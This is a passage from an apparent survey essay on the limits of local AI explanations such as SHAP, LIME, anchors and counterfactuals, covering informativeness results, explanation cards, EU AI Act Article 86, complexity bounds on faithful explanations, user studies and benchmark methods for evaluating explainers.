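Limiting the depth removes this freedom. By completeness, the SHAP values reveal the model's average output. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and if it needs all eight to fit a set of random labels, it may be unable to match that average too. However, Günther and colleagues show that when two features are always equal in the data, SHAP can be uninformative even about simple functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. Cells where the two features differ never occur in the data, so the function's values there can be set to produce any required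 SHAP values.

An anchor with 95 per cent precision fails for deep trees for a similar reason. The tree can isolate every random input in a tiny leaf with the wrong label, but these leaves have almost no probability, so the precision stays at 95 per cent. This can't happen with a perfect anchor, because every input the rule covers must have the same label.

A counterfactual found by a local search adds one labelled point, which a flexible model can fit along with the others. In a small tree, the extra point uses up capacity. A tree of depth 2 has four leaves, so if the applicant and her counterfactual occupy separate leaves, only two remain for the random labels. If the model's steepness is limited, the counterfactual also determines the outcome in a region around it. For example, if a bank approves scores of at least 0.5, the counterfactual scores 0.7, and the score can change by at most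 0.1 per £1,000 of income, then any income within £2,000 of the counterfactual income leads to approval, provided the other features stay the same. The nearest counterfactual gives a region around the applicant herself, because every smaller change leaves her outcome unchanged.

### Adding a region to the explanation

When the model class is too large, Günther and colleagues propose adding information to the explanation. A *locally stable* gradient comes with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$. The provider states that the gradients at any two points within a distance $r$ of the input differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those points. This limits the model's curvature only near that input. With $\delta=2$ and $r=0.1$, the straight-line prediction is wrong by at most 0.01 throughout the ball. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is informative for all differentiable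 functions with a fixed limit on steepness, whereas the gradient alone is not. The result assumes that the provider's statement is true, and certifying it for a trained network requires a separate proof.

Several of the same researchers have since extended this repair to counterfactuals and SHAP. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 32-year-old who would get a loan with another $10,000 in her account. If saving that takes two years, she will reapply at 34, an age the original counterfactual doesn't cover. They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative on its own, but informative if it comes with either a box of inputs around it that all lead to approval or a box around the applicant in which the same change gets everyone approved.

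Their *explanation card* describes these boxes in words. On the card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, a refused applicant is advised to open a savings account and increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as her savings are above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account, but a change in her job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

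For SHAP, the provider states a tolerance for each SHAP value, which is how much that value can vary within a region. If three features have tolerances of 0.02 each, completeness implies that the model's output stays within 0.06 of the output being explained. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with sufficiently small tolerances are informative.

Stable SHAP values can still mislead. In a model that predicts heart disease, the SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, yet raising that patient's own age lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP value for age had gone up, but changing age could also change the SHAP values for the other features. The card for doctors also shows how the prediction changes when only age is varied for each patient in the region. It draws an envelope around these changes, and a wide envelope means that the doctor should not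 read the SHAP plot as a description of the model.

The plot is approximately right if, within the region, the part of each SHAP value that its own feature doesn't account for has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$. An additive model then fits the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 10 features and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 0.01. No user studies have tested the cards yet, so we don't know whether doctors or loan applicants would interpret them correctly.

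### Whether an informative explanation is a useful one

Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Their definition requires only that the complexity fall, no matter how little. A gradient is informative whether the curvature limit is 2 or 200, although with a limit of 200 it may be useless at a distance of 0.1. Similarly, a counterfactual can be informative even if the box that comes with it is too small for any applicant to aim for. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of *how much* an explanation reveals is still missing. Their definition also doesn't identify what the reader has learned or how she could extract it.

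The claim that informativeness is necessary is more doubtful. Suppose an anchor states that the model approves 95 per cent of applicants who earn over £45,000 and have never missed a payment. For deep trees this anchor is uninformative, yet it is useful to a new applicant from the same population. If she satisfies the rule, she has a 95 per cent chance of approval. Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this because it allows one to choose the function after seeing the random inputs and labels. The bank chose its model before the new applicant arrived, so it can't have created a tiny leaf specifically for her. A negative result of this kind rules out firm conclusions about particular other inputs, but it still allows some conclusions about averages.

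One could also object that an explanation should account for a single decision and need not reveal the rest of the model. SHAP's division of the difference between an applicant's score and the average is correct even if it doesn't determine anyone else's score. Günther and colleagues reply that all practical explainers examine the model at other inputs, so it is reasonable to ask what the explanations reveal about the model at those inputs. They also doubt that an explainer can be judged formally by treating each explanation in isolation. The reply is persuasive for a user who wants to act on an explanation, since she needs to know what the model will do after something changes. It matters less to someone who only wants an account of a past decision.

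A simple model need not be small or inaccurate. Günther and colleagues cite work that built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. A developer who trained such a model and reported its curvature could give informative gradients for it. The negative results apply when the reader has no assurance that the curvature is low, even if it is.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk systems. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the impact harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.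 The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. EU data protection law, for instance, requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions.

In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc explanations could be appropriate under the Act. They argued that the recipient can't deduce anything tangible from such an explanation unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. By contrast, the 2026 paper on explanation cards suggests that a bank could use a card from the system's developer as a starting point for the explanation it owes the applicant.

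Neither position settles what the law requires. An account of a decision's main elements need not let the recipient predict other decisions, so a court could accept an explanation that is uninformative in the mathematical sense. A court could also reject an informative explanation because the applicant can't understand it. The mathematical results are more relevant to whether she can rely on the explanation when she reapplies.

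The date from which Article 86 applies has also become less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, so on this reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a refused applicant may have difficulty enforcing the right before December 2027.

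## Short explanations and complete fidelity

An applicant needs an explanation that is reliable and short enough to read. If being reliable means matching the model on every input, a simple counting argument shows that an explanation usually cannot be both.

Suppose a bank's model takes ten yes/no features and returns "approve" or "refuse". There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible applicants, and the model may give either answer to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible models. There are fewer than $2^{801}$ texts of at most 800 bits (about 100 characters), and under any fixed rule for reading them, each text describes at most one model. Fewer than one in $2^{223}$ of the possible models therefore has an exact description this short. A different notation can change which models have short descriptions, but the same limit applies.

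The description can be shorter if it may contain errors. A text of 769 bits can list the model's answers for 768 of the applicants and use the last bit for the more common answer among the other 256. It is wrong for at most 128 applicants, or 12.5 per cent, whichever of the $2^{1024}$ models the bank uses. But this text is only a table of answers, and reading it would not teach anyone much about the model.

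### The shortest program

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a theory of explanation on the counting argument. It measures length by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(f)$, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function $f$. A rule with a single income threshold has low complexity. A table of 1,024 coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about 1,024 bits, because no program is much shorter than one that lists them. The choice of programming language changes $K(f)$ by at most a fixed constant. No general method can compute $K(f)$, but the length of any program that computes $f$ is an upper bound.

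Rao's *complexity gap theorem* states that if an explanation $g$ has $K(g)<K(f)-c$, for a fixed constant $c$, then $g$ and the model $f$ differ on at least one input. This holds because if $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not exceed $K(g)$ by more than $c$.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input, and for a model that returns a score, the difference can be tiny. For example, if a linear credit model has ten features between 0 and 1 and coefficients with 16 decimal places, rounding the coefficients to three places makes the description much shorter and changes no applicant's score by more than 0.005.

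Rao also claims a stronger result, that for almost all yes/no functions of $n$ features, any description more than about $n$ bits shorter than the full table of $2^n$ answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The partial table in the bank example shows that this can't be right. It lists three quarters of the answers, needs one more bit, and is wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. Rao's proof works only for descriptions up to about 18 per cent as long as the full table. For ten features, it still shows that for over 99.9 per cent of possible models, any description of 170 bits, or about 20 characters, is wrong on more than a quarter of inputs.

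### More features, longer descriptions

Real models are not random tables, and similar inputs often get similar outputs. Rao therefore considers models whose $d$ features run from 0 to 1 and whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. One way to describe such a model is to divide each feature's range into $m$ equal parts and report the output at the centre of each of the $m^d$ cells. No point in a cell is further than $\sqrt d/(2m)$ from the centre, so the error is at most

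$$\frac{L\sqrt d}{2m}.$$

With $L=1$ and a permitted error of 0.1, a model with one feature needs 5 cells, one with four features needs 10,000, and one with nine needs about 38 billion.

These figures are upper bounds, so a shorter description might be enough. Rao's lower bound implies a length of roughly $d\log_2(L/\delta)$ bits for an error of $\delta$, or about 30 bits for nine features and an error of 0.1. This length grows only in proportion to the number of features, so the bound doesn't confirm Rao's claim that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

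A different counting argument shows that the growth is unavoidable for some models. Dividing each of nine features into five parts gives $5^9$ cells, or about 1.95 million. In each cell, the output can form a small cone that points up or down, with a height of 0.1 and a slope of 1. Any two different patterns of cones differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can stay within less than 0.1 of both. Each pattern needs its own description, and almost all of them need nearly two million bits. A linear model of nine features can be just as steep, but ten numbers describe it completely. The exponential growth applies to the worst models in the class, and a trained model need not be one of them.

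Local explanations can be shorter because they cover less. With $L=1$, the output can't change by more than 0.1 within a distance of 0.1, so the single number $f(x_0)$ describes the model there to that accuracy. Rao argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$, where $r$ is the radius of the region. But the proof holds only when a single constant value describes the whole region accurately enough. For larger regions, Rao proposes a program that finds the right cell and returns its value, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store the values. Smaller cones inside the region would again make the description grow exponentially with the number of features.

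Rao gives the local result as a reason why methods like LIME and SHAP can be more tractable than global ones. The result fits LIME better, since SHAP values don't describe the model near the input. Even for LIME, the shortest accurate explanation in a small region may be "the score stays near 0.7", which names no features.

### An explanation as part of a compressed file

Rao's results concern the model alone. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider the task and how well the AI does it. They argue that four conditions can't all hold together:

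- the task is complex;
- the AI performs well;
- people can understand the explanation;
- the explanation is completely faithful.

They define a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program can compute the AI's output probabilities to any precision. Because understanding is hard to define, they use shortness in its place. They regard shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, so if no short explanation exists, no understandable one does either.

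Let $x$ be a question and $y$ the right answer, and let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the AI gives to that answer. Let $\ell_x$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on $x$, and let $C(y\mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that turns $x$ into $y$. Averaged over questions and answers, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell_X+2\log_2(\ell_X+1)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y\mid X)\bigr]+c .$$

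The first term measures poor performance. It is 0 if the AI is certain of the right answer and 3 bits if it gives that answer a probability of 1/8. The second term is the explanation's length plus a small correction. The right-hand side is the complexity of the task, up to a constant $c$ that doesn't depend on the AI. In words, poor performance plus explanation length must be at least the task's complexity.

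The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the AI's probabilities and use them with a standard code to store the right answer $y$ in about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits. A program can then produce $y$ from $x$ using the explanation and the encoded answer, so their combined length can't fall much below $C(y\mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Suppose $C(y\mid x)$ is 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities reduce the encoded answer to 1,000 bits. The explanation must then be at least about 9,000 bits long, or about 1,300 characters of plain text.

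A person can read 1,300 characters in a minute or two. For a single question, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because a program can always store the answer and print it. For a bank's model, it requires only a very short explanation, because a short program can print "approve" or "refuse".

The same proof gives a much stronger result when applied to many questions at once. Suppose the shortest program that answers a million questions is 3 billion bits long, and the AI's probabilities reduce the codes for all the answers to 1 billion bits. A single explanation of the AI's behaviour on all of them must then be about 2 billion bits long. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading English at 238 words a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year, so this explanation would take about six months to read.

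The complexity also has to come from fixed facts, since chance alone doesn't make an explanation long. If each correct answer were a new sequence of 1,000 coin tosses, an AI could give all sequences the same probability, and one sentence would explain the AI completely. The performance term would be 1,000 bits, but no AI could do better on average. Suzuki and Wang therefore don't measure complexity by entropy, the average unpredictability of the answers. The performance term is already at least as large as the entropy, so a bound based on entropy wouldn't limit how short the explanation could be.

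They conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible, but the inequality can't be used to work out how much faithfulness one must give up, because it covers only completely faithful explanations. They leave partial faithfulness to future work. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were never meant to give a complete description, so the inequality doesn't show that they fail at their intended purpose.

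Rao draws the stronger political conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. This matters more for a law that requires a faithful copy of the whole model than for Article 86, which requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision.

### One explanation for every version of an input

The conflict also arises for a single input when an explainer works by removing features. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, give the example of an AI that recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient with three positive test results, A, B and C. The AI explains the dose by giving the results weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what it would recommend without C and expects 2 units, the sum of the weights for A and B. The AI instead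 recommends 3 units and gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. Both sets of weights add up to the recommended dose, but the first set led the doctor to predict the wrong dose without C.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an explainer can't always combine three properties. *Interpretability* means that the explanation belongs to a chosen class of simple functions, such as linear ones. *Efficiency* means that the explanation matches the model's output on the input it explains, as SHAP's completeness property ensures. *Consistency* here means that the explainer returns the same function for every version of the input. An explainer with all three properties would return one simple function that matches the model on every version of the input, so the model itself would have to be simple.

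They also consider a compromise in which different groups of versions get different explanations. The total error plus the total distance of these explanations from their average is at least the error of the best single explanation. This follows from the triangle inequality, since going from the model to the average through a local explanation can't be shorter than going directly.

Where consistency is essential, they suggest replacing efficiency with *truthfulness*. A truthful explanation captures everything in the model that the chosen terms can express, such as the effects of single features and pairs, and leaves out the rest. It can therefore still misstate the model's output. At the input (2, 1), the earlier product model $x_1x_2$ returns 2 when both features are present and 0 when either is removed. The equally weighted linear fit is truthful about single-feature effects, but it gives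 1.5 instead of 2 for the full input and is also wrong by 0.5 on the three versions with features removed, because it has no term for the interaction.

Their own explainer, Harmonica, fits a function with terms for single features, pairs and sometimes triples. On ImageNet photographs divided into 16 patches, they measured how much each explainer missed of the model behavior that terms with up to three patches can express. The version with triples scored 0.246, where lower is better, compared with 0.738 for LIME and 2.023 for SHAP. But LIME and SHAP give only one weight to each patch, while a function with pairs and triples can have up to 697 terms. The version with pairs scored 0.660, worse than the 0.430 of Faith-SHAP, which also uses pairs.

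The paper's largest improvement, an error 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, comes from fitting nine separate functions for different versions of the same photograph. The reader would therefore have more to read and have to know which function applied. The experiments show how much accuracy the extra terms and functions can add, but they didn't test whether anyone could use the longer explanations.

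### When a small tree is enough

Some models have short and accurate explanations. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) studies which ones, and treats a model as interpretable if a simple decision tree can approximate it. The theory distinguishes three cases, depending on the tests allowed in the tree and how much the tree must grow as the required accuracy rises. In the first, no tree can come arbitrarily close to the model. In the second, a tree can reach any accuracy, but no limit on its depth holds for every population. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

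If a bank's loan model approves everyone who earns over £30,000 and has never missed a payment, a decision tree with two questions matches it exactly, whoever applies. Now suppose the model approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt, but each question in the tree may compare only one feature with a threshold. If incomes and debts are independent and evenly spread over the same range, a tree with ten leaves, which divides income into five bands and uses one debt threshold in each, can be wrong for 5 per cent of applicants. If instead every applicant's debt is within 1 per cent of that range from their income, the same tree is wrong for nearly half of them. A finer tree would make fewer errors, but it could be wrong just as often for another population. A tree that could compare income with debt directly would need only one question.

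So an explanation can be short because the model is simple, because the population is easy, or because the vocabulary suits the model. The counting argument doesn't rule out any of these, because it covers all possible functions and training produces only a tiny, unusual share of them. The ResNet-101 that Zhang and colleagues explained has about 45 million parameters, or about 1.4 billion bits at 32 bits each. A random yes/no function of its 224-by-224-pixel colour input images would typically take about $2^{1{,}200{,}000}$ bits to describe. The trained network is therefore far more compressible than a random function, although reading its parameters at Suzuki and Wang's speed would still take more than four months. Nobody knows how much shorter than the parameter list the shortest exact description is.

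A short description may also be impossible to use. A few lines of code can compute the digits of π, but reading the code doesn't tell anyone the billionth digit. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. A person who wants to predict a model's output from a description has to carry out the steps it describes as well as read them.

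### Experiments with readers

Experiments can test whether people understand an explanation by asking them to use it. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave participants sets of if-then rules and asked them to work out the output, check a proposed output, or decide whether a change to the input would change the output. The researchers varied the size of the rule sets, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition recurred. Greater complexity generally slowed people down, but new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. Two explanations of the same length can therefore take different amounts of effort to use.

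Length can also affect one task differently from another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But seeing the coefficients made people less able to notice and correct the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information to process. The coefficients were a complete and exact explanation of the model, so poor fidelity can't account for the result.

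A fair test of a post-hoc explainer has to prevent the explanation from giving away the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this by having people predict a model's outputs on new inputs before and after studying explanations of other inputs. In a second test, people saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a prototype-based explainer helped people predict outputs for altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones had helped them.

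In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested several image attribution methods with 1,150 people in three realistic situations. How much a method helped people understand the model also varied widely between situations.

Even people trained in data science can misread a compact plot. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about SHAP and an interpretable additive model. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study had no control group working without explanations, so it doesn't measure how much the tools helped or harmed their work.

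### Why theorems use size instead

A theorem about understandability requires a number that can be calculated from the explanation. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, but find that the published formulas measure size in different ways. The experiments suggest why no better measure has been accepted. Effort depends on which concepts an explanation uses, how many it uses, and what the reader already knows. An explanation that helps with one task can also hinder another.

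One could instead define understandability as the share of a model's outputs that a certain group of people predicts correctly within five minutes. This measure is reasonable, but finding its value requires an experiment, and the result may differ for another model or group. A theorem could assume such a result, for example that loan officers can correctly apply any list of up to five rules. One could then prove that a five-rule list with a certain fidelity exists, but the claim about loan officers would still rest on the experiment.

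The size of an explanation can be used to prove that an understandable one is impossible, because nobody can understand an explanation they don't have time to read. But proving that an explanation is short doesn't prove that it is understandable, since a doctor may not understand one with only five features.

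## Scoring explanations where the right answer is known

Without a theorem, researchers can still test an explainer by building cases whose right explanation they know in advance, or by using a score that stands in for the right explanation. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) lists three sources of known answers: the internals of a transparent model, the process that generated artificial data, and people's annotations of real data. Annotations measure agreement with people, as the hand-drawn boxes did for Grad-CAM. The other two sources are more defensible as the right answer, but they can give opposite answers about the same feature.

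### Models with known contributions

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests explainers on models that are sums of separate terms, each depending on one or more features. For $f(x)=x_1+x_2x_3$ at the input (2, 3, 4), the terms contribute 2 and 12. LIME and SHAP give one number per feature, so neither gives a number for the product. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add the explainer's numbers for $x_2$ and $x_3$ and compare the total with 12, ignoring how the explainer divides that total between the two features.

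Carmichael and Scheirer must also convert the explainers' numbers. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so they add the average back. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear function, so they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. They measure the error mainly by *cosine distance*, which is 0 if the explainer's list of contributions is proportional to the true list, 1 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

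The table gives the average error for models trained on real data. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates the observational values, and Carmichael and Scheirer did not run it on data with categorical features.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Generalized additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
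| COMPAS | Generalized additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO home-equity credit | Generalized additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO home-equity credit | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP does well largely because of how the right answer was chosen. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that when a feature doesn't interact with others, its interventional SHAP value is the feature's own term minus its average. For a group of interacting features, completeness gives the same result for the group's total. Exact interventional values would therefore have zero error on every model of this kind. The experiment tests how accurately the software estimates those values, but not whether they are the right values to estimate. The same choice puts SHAPR at a disadvantage,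 because observational values spread credit over correlated features and the test counts that as an error.

LIME has a different disadvantage because it estimates slopes. Where a term of the model has levelled off, the slope is zero, so even a perfect local line gives the feature a contribution of zero, however much the term adds to the output. An earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, criticises a benchmark by Guidotti for treating the gradient, rather than the contribution, as the right answer, because a feature can have a negative slope and a positive contribution. That is true, but a benchmark that accepts only slopes or only contributions will favour the explainers that report them.

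Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 artificial models by combining random operations into formulas such as $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$. The error of every explainer grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction, though SHAP's stayed lowest. LIME failed to run on many of the models, and the large ones it could explain were simpler, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as the number of features rose.

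An explainer's contributions add up to a prediction of the model's output, so one can also rank explainers by how accurate that prediction is. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, this ranking was identical to the ranking by how closely the contributions matched the true ones. For the additive model of FICO credit data, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.2. These correlations are rough because each dataset had only four explainers, but they show that contributions can add up to an accurate prediction even when they are individually inaccurate.

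Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions between features. A good result is harder to generalize, because if every feature interacts with every other, all of them fall into one group and any explainer that satisfies completeness passes. In the earlier version of the work, they acknowledge that this would make the test uninformative for most deep networks.

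### Why an unrelated feature gets weight

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features are related to the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that an explainer should mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically related to the label.

One example is a disease that is equally common in men and women and raises the level of a substance in the blood. Men and women have different normal levels of the substance. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately, although sex alone gives no information about who is ill. A feature like this is a *suppressor variable*, which improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

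Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the best model and several explainers do in the simplest such case. The label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1=y+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2 .$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. They are independent of the label, so $x_2$ is too. But $x_2$ does give information about the noise in $x_1$. For a given $x_2$, the average of $\eta_1$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and subtracting this from $x_1$ gives

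$$f(x)=x_1-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 .$$

The sign of this function is the most accurate possible prediction of the label. The subtraction reduces the noise variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_1^2(1-c^2)$.

With $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the coefficient of $x_2$ is about −1.01. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is wrong 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for one that uses both features. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, yet in the best model the weight of $x_2$ is slightly larger in absolute value than that of $x_1$.

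Most explainers attribute part of the model's output to $x_2$. Its interventional SHAP value is $-1.01x_2$, and LIME's weights are roughly proportional to the model's coefficients. Observational SHAP has the same problem. Learning $x_2$ first leaves the expected output unchanged, but learning it after $x_1$ changes the expected output, so the average of the two changes is generally not zero. Counterfactual explanations also involve $x_2$. For an input of (1, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.51, 0.50), so reaching it means changing both features.

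The explainer *Pattern* reports the covariance between each feature and the model's output, so it gives $x_2$ exactly zero. The covariance of $x_2$ with $x_1$ is $c\,s_1s_2$, and the covariance of $x_2$ with the term the model subtracts is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,s_2^2$. These are equal, so they cancel.

The problem also appears with more features. The 2023 benchmark co-authored by Budding uses artificial images in which some pixels carry information about the class and others, called suppressors, carry only noise that the informative pixels share. Most of the explainers tested on linear classifiers of these images, including LIME, SHAP and anchors, couldn't distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

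### Wrong about the data, or right about the model?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these explainers can't reliably serve the purposes people use them for. A doctor who sees that a model gives weight to sex may reject a good model, or start to believe that sex affects disease risk. A researcher looking for the causes of a disease may follow up a feature that has nothing to do with it. An employer who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute can't tell from this whether the model discriminates or is removing the attribute's influence from another feature. Haufe and colleagues argue that all these uses assume that a feature with a non-zero attribution is statistically associated with the label.

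But the model does use $x_2$. If an engineer trusted the zero that Pattern assigns to it and deleted the column, the error rate would rise from 3.1 to 13.2 per cent. The non-zero weight therefore describes the model's calculation correctly. The benchmark paper distinguishes features that influence a model from features that are related to the label, and notes that most explainers are meant to identify the first kind.

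Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" is a clear idea. In their simplest example, $x_1=y-x_2$ and the model returns $x_1+x_2$, which equals $y$. Changing $x_2$ in the real world also changes $x_1$, so the output stays the same. But changing only the value of $x_2$ entered into the model does change the output. Janzing and colleagues drew the same distinction between a person's attributes and the numbers entered into the algorithm when they defended interventional SHAP. An attribution that is correct for the entered numbers can still mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the attributes.

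Defining importance as association with the label can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two features are independently 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is their product. Each feature on its own is independent of the label, so neither would count as important, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time, and they leave non-linear cases to future work. Their definition is more convincing as a warning about what readers may conclude from an attribution than as a general test of whether the attribution is correct.

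Researchers often mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. Of these, 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper claimed that its SHAP values gave guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer, and another claimed that they showed what satisfies hotel guests.

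Ragodos and colleagues simulated data from linear formulas, trained models on the data, and compared the explanations with the true effects. SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of an effect wrong, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. For SHAP, this happens mainly because its values compare a person with the average, so a feature that raises the output gets a negative value for someone who is below average on that feature.

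Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average improved the results, and so did averaging explanations from several accurate models, but neither removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Deleting, retraining and scrambling

For an ordinary network trained on real data, nobody knows the true contributions or the process that generated the data, so researchers use substitute scores. *Unifying VXAI* collected such scores from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups.

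Deletion tests are among the most common ways to score explanations. They remove the top-ranked features and record how far the model's output or accuracy falls. But removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else. A photograph with a fifth of its area painted grey is unlike anything in the training set, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing part contained evidence for the class.

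The choice of replacement can also determine which explainer scores best, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiments. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that one can define the alterations so that a deletion score exactly reproduces LIME or SHAP, giving that explainer a perfect score. For instance, a deletion test that sets one feature at a time to zero performs the same calculation as occlusion.

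Haufe and colleagues raise another objection to deletion tests. In the Gaussian example, removing $x_2$ makes the classifier much less accurate, so an explanation that credits $x_2$ counts as faithful under the test. They regard this as a flaw that the test shares with the explainers, but it is the correct result for someone who wants to know what the model uses.

Deleting features can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and retraining tests are designed to avoid this problem. In *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), which Hooker and others proposed in 2019, the researcher deletes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen altered inputs during training, but it may rely on different features from the original. If a table has two identical columns and the original model uses only the first, a correct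 explanation ranks that column at the top. After its deletion, the new model can use the second column and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. The test measures whether the data contain a substitute for the deleted features, which may be useful to know but doesn't show whether the original model used them.

In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed a more basic check, the randomization test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. The test became well known because some heatmaps that look convincing mostly trace the edges of objects, as a simple image filter would without any training.

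An explainer can pass this test and still give wrong explanations. If someone reversed the sign of every number in a perfect explanation, the result would be completely wrong but would still change whenever the weights did. Grad-CAM, for example, passes this test but failed Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test with the blocked network.

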